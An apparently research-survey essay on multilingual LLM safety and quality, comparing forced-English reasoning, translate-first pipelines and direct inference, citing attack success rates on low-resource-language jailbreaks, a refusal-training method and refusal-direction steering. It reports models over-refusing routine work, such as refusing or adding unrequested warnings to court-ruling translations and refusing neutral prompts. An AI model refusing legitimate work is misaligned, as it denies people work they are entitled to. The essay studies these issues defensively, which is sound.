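A model converts Swahili words into shared concepts whichever language it writes in, so forcing it to write in English won't correct a misreading of the prompt. Forced English does change the writing, because each step of a reasoning trace becomes input for the next, and the model has seen far more worked solutions and refusals in English than in Swahili. Forcing English should therefore help most where a model reads a language much better than it writes it.

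### Which matters more, the language of the request or of the answer

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *English as Defense Proxy*, ran the most direct test of forced English as a defence. They gave harmful requests from MultiJail to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, under three conditions: request and answer both in the target language, only the request in English, and only the answer in English. Another model translated the answers into English, and a guard model then judged them. The table gives attack success rates.

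| Model and language group | Both in the target language | English request, target-language answer | Target-language request, English answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, high-resource | 2.08% | 1.93% | 1.19% |
| Llama 3, medium-resource | 5.17% | 2.59% | 0.86% |
| Llama 3, low-resource | 18.79% | 13.00% | 2.89% |
| DeepSeek, high-resource | 10.62% | 5.97% | 5.31% |
| DeepSeek, medium-resource | 31.99% | 22.79% | 6.80% |
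| DeepSeek, low-resource | 28.04% | 27.10% | 4.05% |

For low-resource languages, putting the request in English removed less than a third of the successful attacks on Llama and almost none of those on DeepSeek. It should have removed most of them if the models had failed mainly because they didn't recognise harm in the request. Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is that the models had not learned to refuse when writing in these languages. That explanation fits the low-resource rows well but fits DeepSeek's high-resource row less well, since there an English request helped almost as much as an English answer.

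The low rates in the last column are unlikely to be due to incomprehension. The models received the same low-resource requests as in the first column, where they understood enough to give harmful answers up to 28 per cent of the time, and English is the language in which they are best able to write something harmful. The rates for answers in low-resource languages may well be lower because the models are less able to write in those languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the study of tool use in seven languages, includes an automated audit of 200 harmless answers that small models gave when instructed to work in Chinese or Hindi. The audit classed 40.0 per cent as real refusals and 51.5 per cent as failures to produce a usable answer or objections to the language.

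The table has a serious limitation because it includes only requests for which the model used the right language in all three arrangements. Models sometimes ignored the instruction about which language to answer in, and an operator can't discard those cases.

In a more realistic test from the same study, the researchers told the models to think and answer in English and counted every request. Llama's attack success rate in low-resource languages fell from 25.1 to 5.40 per cent, and DeepSeek's from 29.7 to 12.38 per cent. Across all ten languages, Llama's rate fell from 10.9 to 3.08 per cent and DeepSeek's from 22.4 to 9.27 per cent. The instruction stopped more than half of the successful attacks, but DeepSeek's rate in low-resource languages was still three times the 4.05 per cent in the table. These are old, weak models that don't write the long traces of current reasoning models. The researchers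 didn't measure how the instruction affected the models' usefulness in other languages.

### Training a model to refuse in the user's language

Zhang, Guo and colleagues then developed a training method called E-Proxy, which uses English during training but doesn't make the finished model answer in English. They took 50 harmful requests in English, added an instruction such as "Please answer in Swahili" before each one, and paired each request with a standard refusal in the specified language. Doing this for ten languages produced 500 examples. The usual alternative is to translate both the request and the refusal.

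The trained models were then tested on MultiJail requests in the original languages, without the English wording used in training. The table compares them with the untrained models and with models trained on fully translated examples. The last two columns give scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

| Model | Training | Attack success rate | English score | Score in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
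| Llama 3 | None | 10.9% | 61.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3 | Translated examples | 1.05% | 56.0 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3 | E-Proxy | 0.22% | 61.0 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek | None | 22.4% | 47.0 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek | Translated examples | 2.16% | 48.0 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek | E-Proxy | 0.92% | 48.0 | 30.6 |

E-Proxy blocked more than 99 per cent of the harmful requests on both models. In other languages, Llama kept 94 per cent of its score and DeepSeek kept 97 per cent. Neither lost anything in English, though the English test had only 100 questions. Training on translated examples cut Llama's score in other languages almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions. On DeepSeek the two methods were nearly equal in usefulness, so E-Proxy had a large advantage only on Llama.

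The researchers also tried the reverse, training the models on requests in other languages paired with English refusals. Llama's attack success rate was only 0.76 per cent, but its score in other languages fell to 19.2. They attribute this to overfitting, saying the model had begun to refuse whatever it was asked. A developer who trains a model like Llama this way could end up with something close to a language gate.

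The study doesn't test whether the model refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Knowledge questions can reveal a model that refuses everything, but they don't detect this narrower problem. Every E-Proxy training example ends in a refusal, so a model could learn to treat "Please answer in Swahili" as a warning sign in itself. It might then refuse an English speaker who wants a reply in Swahili for a relative.

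In a small project, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, Al Sahili approached the same problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that already reasoned in the user's language. The results are preliminary and come from a five-week programme that the training organisation BlueDot ran in January 2026. Al Sahili gave the model about 1,000 safety examples, each with a reasoning trace, and measured how often it responded safely to harmful requests in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

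| Safety training | Safe responses, first test set | Safe responses, second test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Training with translated reasoning did best, but most of the improvement over English-only training came from translating the requests. Translating the reasoning as well added two points on one test set and one on the other, which is little for a test of one small model scored by an automatic judge. Al Sahili suggests that English traces fit badly with a model that reasons in Thai when prompted in Thai. If so, the result is weak evidence about models that reason in English by default. The project didn't report over-refusals.

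### Refusal signals inside the model

Other researchers have looked for the cause by examining the model's internal state just before it starts to answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and recorded that state for each. In each language, they subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

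r = (mean state, harmful) − (mean state, harmless)

The result, r, is called the refusal direction, and moving the model's state along it makes a refusal more likely. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, and moving the state along the English one made models refuse in other languages too. With this change, Google's Gemma 2 9B complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages, though in Yoruba it still complied with 28 per cent, down from 58.

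These models use the same refusal mechanism across languages, but requests in languages other than English don't trigger it as reliably. In English, the models' internal states for harmful and harmless requests formed two fairly distinct groups. In other languages the groups were closer together or overlapped, and the harmful requests that the model complied with lay between them. Wang and colleagues measured this separation with a silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. The score is a poor guide to compliance in any one language, though, since this model complied with 3.5 per cent of harmful requests in German and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba.

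Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found almost no common mechanism in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated how much of the English signal survived in each language:

retained signal = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

A value of 100 per cent means that harmful requests in the other language move the state as far along the English refusal direction as English ones do, and zero means they don't move it along that direction. For literal translations in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the values were between −7 and 9 per cent, except for Swahili in Llama, where the value was 27 per cent.

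The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues mostly used languages with far more text than those Oppong and colleagues studied, and before calculating the directions they removed harmful requests that the model did not tend to refuse. They also looked for the layer where the direction worked best, while Oppong and colleagues took all their figures from layer 16. The results in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* fall in between. Adding the English direction cut Qwen2.5-14B's compliance in Belarusian from 24 to 1 per cent, but only from 88 to 41 per cent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 per cent in Tajik.

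All this seems to suggest that the weakness is in how the model reads the request, whereas the experiment with request and answer languages suggested that it is in the answer. Both can be true. As an invented example, suppose a harmful request produces a refusal signal of 10 in English but only 4 in Swahili. Suppose also that the model refuses at any signal above 3 when it is about to write English, but only above 12 when it is about to write Swahili, because its training included so few Swahili refusals. Whichever language the request is in, the model will then refuse if it is answering in English and comply if it is answering in Swahili, even though the Swahili request produces a much weaker signal. Llama's and DeepSeek's low-resource results follow this pattern.

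The example also suggests that a model told to answer in English will refuse some harmless Swahili requests, if it separates them from harmful ones so poorly that they sometimes produce a signal of 3.5 too. If a language retains almost none of the English signal, as Hausa does, requiring an English answer may not add much protection, unless the model recognises the harm when it restates the request in its English reasoning trace.

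The accounts would conflict if the refusal signal alone decided the outcome and the answer language didn't affect that signal. Neither internal study varied the answer language. An instruction to answer in English is part of the prompt, so it might strengthen the signal before the model writes anything. Researchers could check this by measuring the signal for the same Swahili requests with and without the instruction.

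### When English makes a model less cautious

Forcing a model to use English relies on the model being safer in English, and some models aren't. The Grok models that Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested gave harmful answers most often in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports a different kind of exception in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model advised a country that was already winning in a fictional board game and could gain nothing more from a nuclear attack. Touchent varied the language of the prompt and the language the model had to reason in, with 30 runs of each combination.

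| Prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% chose to launch | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Without any instruction about reasoning, the launch rate for the English prompt was 40 per cent, so telling the model to reason in English more than doubled the rate. Touchent links the effect to moral language, which the model used more often in Japanese although the prompt contained none. The test used one game scenario and did not measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Five of the nine models in the wider study launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language. Still, requiring English reasoning clearly made this model choose the more drastic action more often.

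Models can also over-refuse more in English. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, many of which mentioned race or ethnicity, but refused none of them in Swahili. The study changed the language of the prompt, so Swahili speakers using a translate-first pipeline would probably get these refusals too. It is unknown whether reasoning in English about a Swahili prompt would have the same effect.

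In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) varied the answer language. They asked open models to translate and summarise passages from Swiss criminal rulings. This is routine work for court staff, although the passages describe violent and sexual crimes. The table shows how often three of the models refused to translate a passage or added a warning to the translation, for each target language.

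| Model and response | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, refusals | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, refusals | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, warnings | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |

GPT-OSS refused least when it wrote in English, but writing in English nearly doubled the share of Gemma's translations that came with an unrequested warning. Qwen3 32B neither refused nor added warnings in any language. The effect of English answers on over-refusal therefore varies by model, and a developer has to test the particular one.

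### Accuracy when only the reasoning language changes

Most experiments on helpfulness use mathematics because the answers are easy to check. The s1 researchers took 250 school problems translated by hand and made the 14-billion-parameter model reason about each version in each of 11 languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them. The model got 94.4 per cent right when both the question and the reasoning were in English.

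| Language | Question and reasoning in this language | Question in this language, reasoning in English | Question in English, reasoning in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 88.0 | 88.4 | 94.8 |
| Chinese | 89.2 | 89.6 | 96.8 |
| Thai | 86.4 | 89.2 | 94.8 |
| Bengali | 79.2 | 86.8 | 93.2 |
| Telugu | 54.4 | 60.0 | 84.0 |
| Swahili | 44.4 | 59.6 | 84.0 |

Reasoning in English makes no real difference for French and Chinese speakers here. A Swahili speaker gains 15 points but still gets four wrong answers in ten, because the model's main difficulty was reading Swahili, and reasoning in English can't remove that. When the model could read the question in English, it got 84 per cent right even while reasoning in Swahili (last column). This model comes from early 2025, and newer ones read Swahili better, so both the problem and the gain from English reasoning should have shrunk.

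Reasoning in low-resource languages also takes more computation, because models split words in those languages into more tokens. The s1 model needed about 3.5 times as much computation to reason in Swahili as in French. An operator who pays for each token therefore has a commercial reason to prefer English, whatever its effect on safety.

The advantage of English grows with the difficulty of the question. When Qi and colleagues used fixed opening words to keep DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model in the chosen language, its average accuracy fell from 26 to 17 per cent on AIME and from 40 to 33 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On easy school problems it rose slightly. Without the fixed opening words, the model was free to drift into English or Chinese, so the higher figures don't measure purely English reasoning. Saji and colleagues compared other languages directly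 with English and also found a much wider gap on GPQA than on school problems. Accuracy on GPQA dropped less in Danish, which has plenty of training text, than in the five Indian languages they tested.

Part of that gap arises because Qi and Saji made models reason at length in languages in which they had little or no training to do so. Dobler and colleagues trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters to reason either in English or in the language of the question. Averaged over the languages each model had trained on, the models scored only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher when reasoning in English. The difference was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese. But one model, a Gemma with 1 billion parameters, scored at least ten points higher in English on easy mathematics after training on some single languages, such as Spanish and Swahili,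 and 6.6 points higher after training on all 11 together.

Other work from 2026 agrees that the gap is now modest for many languages:

- *MET* (2026) reports that forcing a small Qwen3 model to reason in the user's language, without extra training, cost 2.17 points on average in a test of moral reasoning.
- Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained a model to reason in Japanese about code, mathematics and science. At best it equalled strong models that reasoned in English.
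- In *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for South-East Asian languages, English reasoning was always at least as accurate as reasoning in the local language, but the strongest models depended on it less than open ones did.

*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* suggests narrowing the remaining gap by copying a block of middle layers from a model trained to reason in English into one trained to reason in, say, French. The resulting model still writes in French but reasons more accurately. This fits the idea that the middle layers do work common to all languages. It would also give French speakers some of the benefit of English reasoning in a trace they can read.

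### Misreadings that the user can't see

Reasoning in English can introduce errors of meaning. Saji and colleagues give the example of a Hindi problem about a man with three remaining pen pals, who each send him two letters a week and get two back. When the model reasoned in English, it took this to mean two letters a week in total and answered that he spends two hours a week writing. It gave the correct answer of three hours when it reasoned in Hindi. The misreading is understandable, because the Hindi sentence is itself a translation and its word for "each" stands between "they" and "week" and could apply to either.

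GPT-4o mini checked the wrong answers that a Qwen model gave after reasoning in English. On school problems, it attributed 77 per cent of the errors in low-resource languages to a mistranslation or omission, compared with 30 per cent in high-resource ones. On GPQA, the figures were 44 and 33 per cent. Native speakers agreed with GPT-4o mini's classifications in 77 per cent of a sample from three Indian languages.

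These are shares of the wrong answers, and English reasoning still produced fewer wrong answers overall. The checker's results also don't show that reasoning in the original language would have avoided the errors. A model that misreads a Telugu sentence when reasoning in English may also misread it when reasoning in Telugu. The Swahili results above suggest this happens often.

The Hindi example shows what the user loses when the trace is in English. If the trace were in Hindi, anyone who reads Hindi could see at once that the model had miscounted the letters. With an English trace, a user who doesn't read English sees only a confident "2 hours". *MET* argues for traces in the user's language for the same reason, since people can check a model's reasoning only if they understand it. But English may be more convenient for a developer who monitors traces for signs of harmful intent. The operator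 could translate the English trace for the user, but the translation would repeat the misreading in fluent Hindi, and the user would have to compare it with the original question to notice the mistake.

A user who doesn't know English is far worse off if the model must also answer in English, and even a person with some English may misunderstand an instruction about a dose or a deadline. But requiring English answers produced the largest safety gains in the test of Llama and DeepSeek. An operator could have the model answer in English, check that the answer is safe and then translate it for the user, though some meaning may be lost in translation.

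## What translation into English does to the quality of answers

A user may get a worse answer when the question is translated into English and the reply is translated back, even if the model is better at English than at the user's language, because the two translations may lose more than the model gains by working in English.

### A break-even rule

Translation helps when

t_in × e × t_out > d

The symbols have these meanings:

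- t_in is the chance that the translation into English preserves what matters in the request.
- e is the model's accuracy on requests in English.
- t_out is the chance that the translation back preserves what matters in the answer.
- d is the model's accuracy under direct inference.

The numbers in this table are only illustrations.

| | t_in | e | t_out | Pipeline | Direct inference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
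| Low-resource language | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| High-resource language | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

In the low-resource language, the pipeline gives 19 more good answers per 100 requests. In the high-resource language, the model is still slightly better in English, but translation loses more good answers than this advantage adds, so the pipeline gives about two fewer per 100 requests.

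Multiplying the three numbers assumes that the steps fail independently. If each step fails on 10 per cent of requests, 73 per cent get through all three when the failures are independent, and 90 per cent when the steps always fail on the same requests. A long message full of slang probably causes trouble at more than one step, so multiplying may slightly underestimate how well translation works. It also counts every mistranslation as a wrong answer, although a model can sometimes work out what the user meant.

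When the answer is a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option, there is nothing to translate back, so t_out is effectively 1. Tests with such answers also don't measure how well the model writes in the user's language under direct inference. Most published comparisons use these tests, so the comparisons mainly show which method better conveys the meaning of the question to the model.

### Early results favoured translation, then divided

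In the first of three well-known studies, *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023), seven small models from the XGLM and LLaMA families answered questions more accurately when they first translated them into English themselves. Averaged over five tests, each model's accuracy rose by between 0.3 and 3.5 percentage points. Because the models did their own translating, the gains show that they had abilities they could not fully use when answering in other languages. A dedicated translation system raised scores further. But people had translated the test questions from English, so translating them back may have partly restored the original wording.

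*Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Llama 2 on six sets of tasks in 24 languages. The table gives ChatGPT's average scores for three methods that all included an instruction to reason step by step.

| Method | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reasoning in the user's language | 53.8 | 41.8 |
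| Question in the user's language, reasoning in English | 59.6 | 49.6 |
| Question translated by Google, reasoning in English | 61.4 | 59.0 |

Translating the question into English added 9.4 points in low-resource languages but only 1.8 in high-resource languages, where most of the gain came from reasoning in English.

Liu and colleagues also took up to 100 real requests in each of ten languages from a website where people shared their ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10. For Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, ChatGPT scored higher more often with the original request than with its English translation, while results for low-resource languages were mixed. Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, did better with the English translations for every language.

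*Breaking the Language Barrier* (Intrator, Halfon and colleagues, 2024) compared translating prompts into English with direct inference, which leaves them in the original language. It tested Google's PaLM 2, which was trained on a large amount of multilingual text. The larger version of the model did better with direct inference in 94 of 108 languages. Translation was consistently better in only seven: Bambara, Cusco-Collao Quechua, Lingala, Oromo, Punjabi, Tigrinya and Tsonga. On a multiple-choice reading test in 104 languages, direct inference scored 88.4 per cent and translation 84.3 per cent.

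Direct inference also had the advantage on tasks in which the model had to write. In one test, the model had to answer with a phrase from a passage and was scored on its overlap with the correct phrase. Direct inference scored 85.9 and the pipeline 78.7. When the researchers compared all the answers in English, so that the pipeline's answers didn't have to be translated back, the scores were 86.7 and 83.1. The gap halved, so the translation back had probably caused much of it.

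Intrator and colleagues also warn against relying on averages, since a few languages with very large gains can outweigh many small losses. They re-examined published results for GPT-4 and found that translation had the higher average score even though direct inference did better in most of the languages.

### The gap in newer models

Translation still helps models that read a language poorly. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on school-level mathematics problems, with GPT-4.1 as the translator. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, on multiple-choice knowledge questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

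| Language | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, translated | DeepSeek, direct | DeepSeek, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.9 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Bengali | 82.9 | 91.2 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| Swahili | 32.5 | 84.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Yoruba | 8.5 | 78.4 | 39.0 | 61.6 |

Translation changed DeepSeek's accuracy by only −0.4 to +1.3 points in Chinese, Spanish, German, Hindi and Indonesian. So in well-supported languages, direct inference now compares better with translation than it used to, at least for large models. Swahili and Yoruba speakers would still get more correct answers through translation. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

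Whether translation into English helps seems to depend more on a model's training than on its age. PaLM 2 handled most low-resource languages better without translation in 2024, but DeepSeek didn't in 2026. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that translation helped most models match claims to existing fact-checks, but Command R+, which was trained on more languages, did better with the untranslated text.

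The break-even rule can show how these results might change if the user also wanted an explanation. Suppose the model could write up its own answer in the user's language without losing anything. For Swahili, translation would then beat DeepSeek's direct inference only if at least 91 per cent of the correct English answers stayed correct when translated back. For Yoruba the figure is 63 per cent. For Qwen3-4B in Yoruba it is only 11 per cent, so even a bad translator would be an improvement. In Korean, where Qwen3-4B scored 89.6 per cent directly and 90.9 per cent with translation, the figure is more than 98 per cent.

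Wu and colleagues report a much larger average gain for DeepSeek, 9.2 points, but more than half of it comes from one odd result in Korean, where DeepSeek scored 36.1 per cent directly and 84.8 per cent with translation. The researchers suggest that Korean was severely underrepresented in training. But a different Korean prompt in the same study gave 77.6 per cent, so the low score more likely comes from the prompt or from how the researchers extracted the answers. Without Korean, the average gain is 4.9 points.

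Equal averages can also hide differences for individual users. In Chinese, at least one of the two methods answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Only direct inference was right on 4.5 per cent, and only translation was right on 4.1 per cent. Some of those differences must be due to chance.

A system can limit translation to the questions that the model doesn't understand. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, confirmed that understanding the question was the main problem. They left the original question in place and put a correct English translation at the start of Qwen3-4B's reasoning trace. Its accuracy on Swahili mathematics rose from 29.3 to 88.0 per cent, while in German it rose only from 88.0 to 89.6. They then trained a detector to identify questions the model had misunderstood. Translating only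 the flagged questions, about 20 per cent of the total, raised average accuracy from 81.1 to 88.0 per cent, compared with 89.4 for translating them all.

Translating only part of a prompt can also help. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) compared up to 24 combinations of translated and untranslated parts across 35 languages, using older models such as GPT-3.5. For questions about a passage, it usually helped to leave the passage in its own language, since the answer had to match its wording. The best combination often beat both translating the whole prompt and translating none of it by a wide margin. But the researchers chose that combination for each language after seeing the scores, so some of the margin is luck.

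### Open-ended answers

Test scores can't show whether a letter or a piece of advice reads well. Researchers have rarely asked native speakers to judge direct and translated answers side by side, so the evidence on this is indirect.

In *MEDAL* (2025), two open models wrote some conversations directly in several languages and others in English, which GPT-4.1 then translated. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the direct versions more natural and culturally appropriate in most languages, though in Spanish the translations were often about as good. This is weak evidence, because automatic judges often disagree with people in multilingual settings. For that reason, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) relied mainly on native speakers to test health chatbots in three Indian languages.

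In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), people rated translated medical texts in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, on a five-point scale. Translations by a language model scored 4.18 for medical accuracy and 3.86 for fluency, compared with 4.53 and 4.33 for human translations. A user would probably understand an answer translated by the model but notice that it read less naturally.

Translation can lose more when the request is a real document. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested ten models on radiology cases with clinical histories from Chinese patients. Translating the histories into English lowered the diagnostic scores of all ten, nine of them significantly. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.59 to 0.40. Even models trained mainly on English did worse, most likely because the translation lost information.

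Machine translation seems to affect exam questions much less. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covers 43 languages, a Claude model solved 85.1 per cent of human-translated mathematics questions and 84.9 per cent of machine-translated ones. An exam question states everything the reader needs, while a clinical history may contain shorthand that a translator misreads. Results from exam questions may therefore make translation look safer than it is for ordinary messages.

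Direct answers in a high-resource language may leave little for translation into English to improve. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, Chinese answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 all had a median overall quality of 5 out of 5. Their medians on a more detailed scale from 16 to 80 ranged from 51.0 to 64.5, so the answers weren't perfect. German is also a major language, but *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* found that almost all the chatbots it tested scored higher in English than in German. This supports using English, but a German speaker would also have to rely on the translation of both the question and the answer.

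Studies of questions about local culture give conflicting results. In *CulturALL* (2026), accuracy was 36.4 per cent on English translations, about eight points lower than on the originals. But *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that nearly all of 26 models answered cultural questions worse in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English. Translation may remove local meaning from a question, but a model may be too weak in the original language to use that meaning.

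### How translation goes wrong

English often lacks distinctions that other languages require. The Spanish *mi prima*, a female cousin, becomes "my cousin" in English, and the translation back may turn her into *mi primo*, a male cousin. German distinguishes the informal *du* from the formal *Sie*, but both become "you" in English. If a user asks for a note to a close friend, the translated note may address the friend as *Sie*.

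Translation can turn names into ordinary words. *Deniz ne zaman gelecek?* is Turkish for "When will Deniz come?", but *deniz* also means "sea", so a translator might write "When will the sea come?" Translation can also make terms too general. *PerCul* (2025), a test built from Persian stories, describes distinct Persian terms that all became "sugar bowl" in English. Some translations instead added a descriptive phrase that gave the model a clue to the answer.

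Translation is especially damaging when the user is asking about the wording itself. A learner might ask whether the French sentence *Je suis allé à le marché* is correct. It isn't, because *à le* should be *au*. But a good translator will produce "I went to the market", and a model given only the translation will find nothing wrong. A quotation translated into English and back is also unlikely to match its source word for word.

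A single translated word can break code. A program that searches a Spanish spreadsheet for *rojo* will find nothing if the translator changes the search term to "red". The pipeline could copy code and quotations unchanged, but it would first have to recognise them, which is difficult when a user mixes them with ordinary text.

Careful instructions can prevent some of these errors. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to translate medical conversations into Japanese, with instructions to preserve politeness and urgency, leave numbers, units and abbreviations unchanged, and keep typos and incomplete sentences. When Al Sahili and colleagues chose a translator for their tests, they checked automatically for missing numbers, broken data formats and refusals. Those checks are useful but can't detect a wrong pronoun or an awkward tone.

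A model may also translate better if it reasons first. In *M-GATE* (2026), reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons between settings with and without it. However, reasoning adds more delay.

Some errors leave the facts correct but make the answer sound foreign. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) warns that an English-to-Japanese translation can be literally accurate without suiting Japanese conventions. Translation can also smooth out rough text. *Use of Commercially Available Large Language Models to Generate Information Leaflets* describes leaflets that models wrote in English and a GPT-4-based system translated into Japanese, partly because the models were more stable in English. The researchers caution that the translator may have made the leaflets clearer.

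### Delay and price

Translation into English can reduce the number of tokens the main model has to process, because the same content takes more tokens in most other languages, and far more in many scripts. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites earlier research in which some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English. A message that needs three times as many tokens as its English version costs three times as much at a fixed price per token. It also takes up three times as much of the context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once.

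The translator also has to process the longer text, so a translate-first pipeline isn't necessarily cheaper. For example, if a question takes 100 tokens in English and its answer takes 300, then in a language that needs three times as many tokens, the translator has to read a 300-token question and write a 900-token answer.

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inference | 300 | 900 |
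| Pipeline: translate the question | 300 | 100 |
| Pipeline: answer in English | 100 | 300 |
| Pipeline: translate the answer | 300 | 900 |

The pipeline reads 700 tokens and writes 1,300. If the same model handles every step, the pipeline costs more than direct inference. It can save money if the translator is much cheaper, because the main model then does only a third of the work. The table excludes reasoning traces, which many models write in English anyway.

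The translator can also cost far more to run than the model that answers. In Kang and Kim's experiment, which used GPT-4.1 to translate and Qwen3-4B to answer, translating every question doubled the cost from 0.19 to 0.39 US cents. The average delay rose only from 11.8 to 12.0 seconds, but these were mathematics problems whose answers did not need translating back. In a conversation, the user would also have to wait for the system to finish at least a sentence or so in English before translating it.

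Kang and Kim then trained the model to call the translator only when needed. The model used the translator for about 20 per cent of questions, cost slightly less than direct inference and had an average delay of 9.3 seconds, partly because its reasoning traces were shorter. It scored 54.4 per cent across four test sets, close to the 55.4 per cent for translating everything.

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found that the same English conversation cost 16 times as much with GPT-4o as with Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. That difference was larger than the extra cost of using an Indian language with either model.

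### Languages that models barely understand

Translation is most justified when a model can hardly read a language but a good translator exists. *BYOL* (2026) tested this for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did well on knowledge questions in English, but their accuracy fell by more than 50 per cent in Inuktitut. Using a purpose-built translator into English recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy by 14.6, 14.4 and 11.5 per cent respectively.

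Translating the answers back into Inuktitut would be harder. The purpose-built translator scored 51.2 out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation when translating into English and 45.7 into Inuktitut, while GPT-5 scored 33.5 and 24.5. Scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-5 was much worse than the purpose-built translator in both directions. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) also found that models had particular trouble translating from English or French into African languages. The knowledge test was multiple-choice, so it didn't measure how useful a full answer in Inuktitut would be.

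People who build services for these users often choose translation anyway. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes a group of farm advice services that mostly reason in English and use dedicated translation systems. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a service that does the same for farmers who send WhatsApp messages in languages such as Urdu, Punjabi and Sindhi, because models often reason more reliably in English. Without translation, these farmers may get a worse answer or none.

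A system could give the model both the Swahili and an English translation of the Tanzanian farmer's question about *dawa*, as Kang and colleagues did with mathematics problems. The model could then use the Swahili to correct the mistranslation "drug". However, it would also receive the original request, which a translate-first pipeline is meant to prevent.

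## How many requests mean the same in any language

Some requests would lose something even with a perfect translator, because English doesn't carry the information they depend on. If such requests were rare, better translators could eventually restore most of the helpfulness lost by limiting a model to English.

### Three ways a request can depend on its language

Some requests are about the language itself, such as those for translations, corrections, lessons and help with wordplay. Suppose a Spanish-speaking child asks why this joke is funny: *¿Qué hace un pez? Nada.* The question is "What does a fish do?", and *nada* means both "it swims" and "nothing". A translator has to choose one meaning, which loses the pun, so a model that sees only the translation might explain the joke wrongly.

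Many questions about law, customs and schools have answers that depend on where the user lives. A parent writes in German that their daughter got a 2 in maths, and asks whether to worry. In Germany a 2 is the second-best mark, but in Russia, where 5 is the best, it is a fail. Translated into English, the German parent's message would be identical to a Russian parent's, although the German parent needs reassurance and the Russian parent's child may need extra help. The original language is a good clue to the school system, and an operator could restore much of that clue by telling the model the user's country.

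Translation sometimes keeps the content of a message but loses its form, which matters when the form shows politeness, closeness or where someone comes from. If a user in Zurich asks in Swiss German for a birthday message to their grandmother, they probably want it in Swiss German. The English model may write something warm, but the translator is likely to return it in Standard German, which Swiss people use for newspapers and official letters. The message would be correct but too formal coming from a grandchild.

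*mCSQA* (2024), a set of commonsense questions that people and language models wrote in several languages, contains similar cases. In some Dutch and Russian questions, answer options with different meanings became identical when translated into English. In a Japanese question about a female singer, translation turned all the options into names of seafood.

### An estimate from ChatGPT conversations

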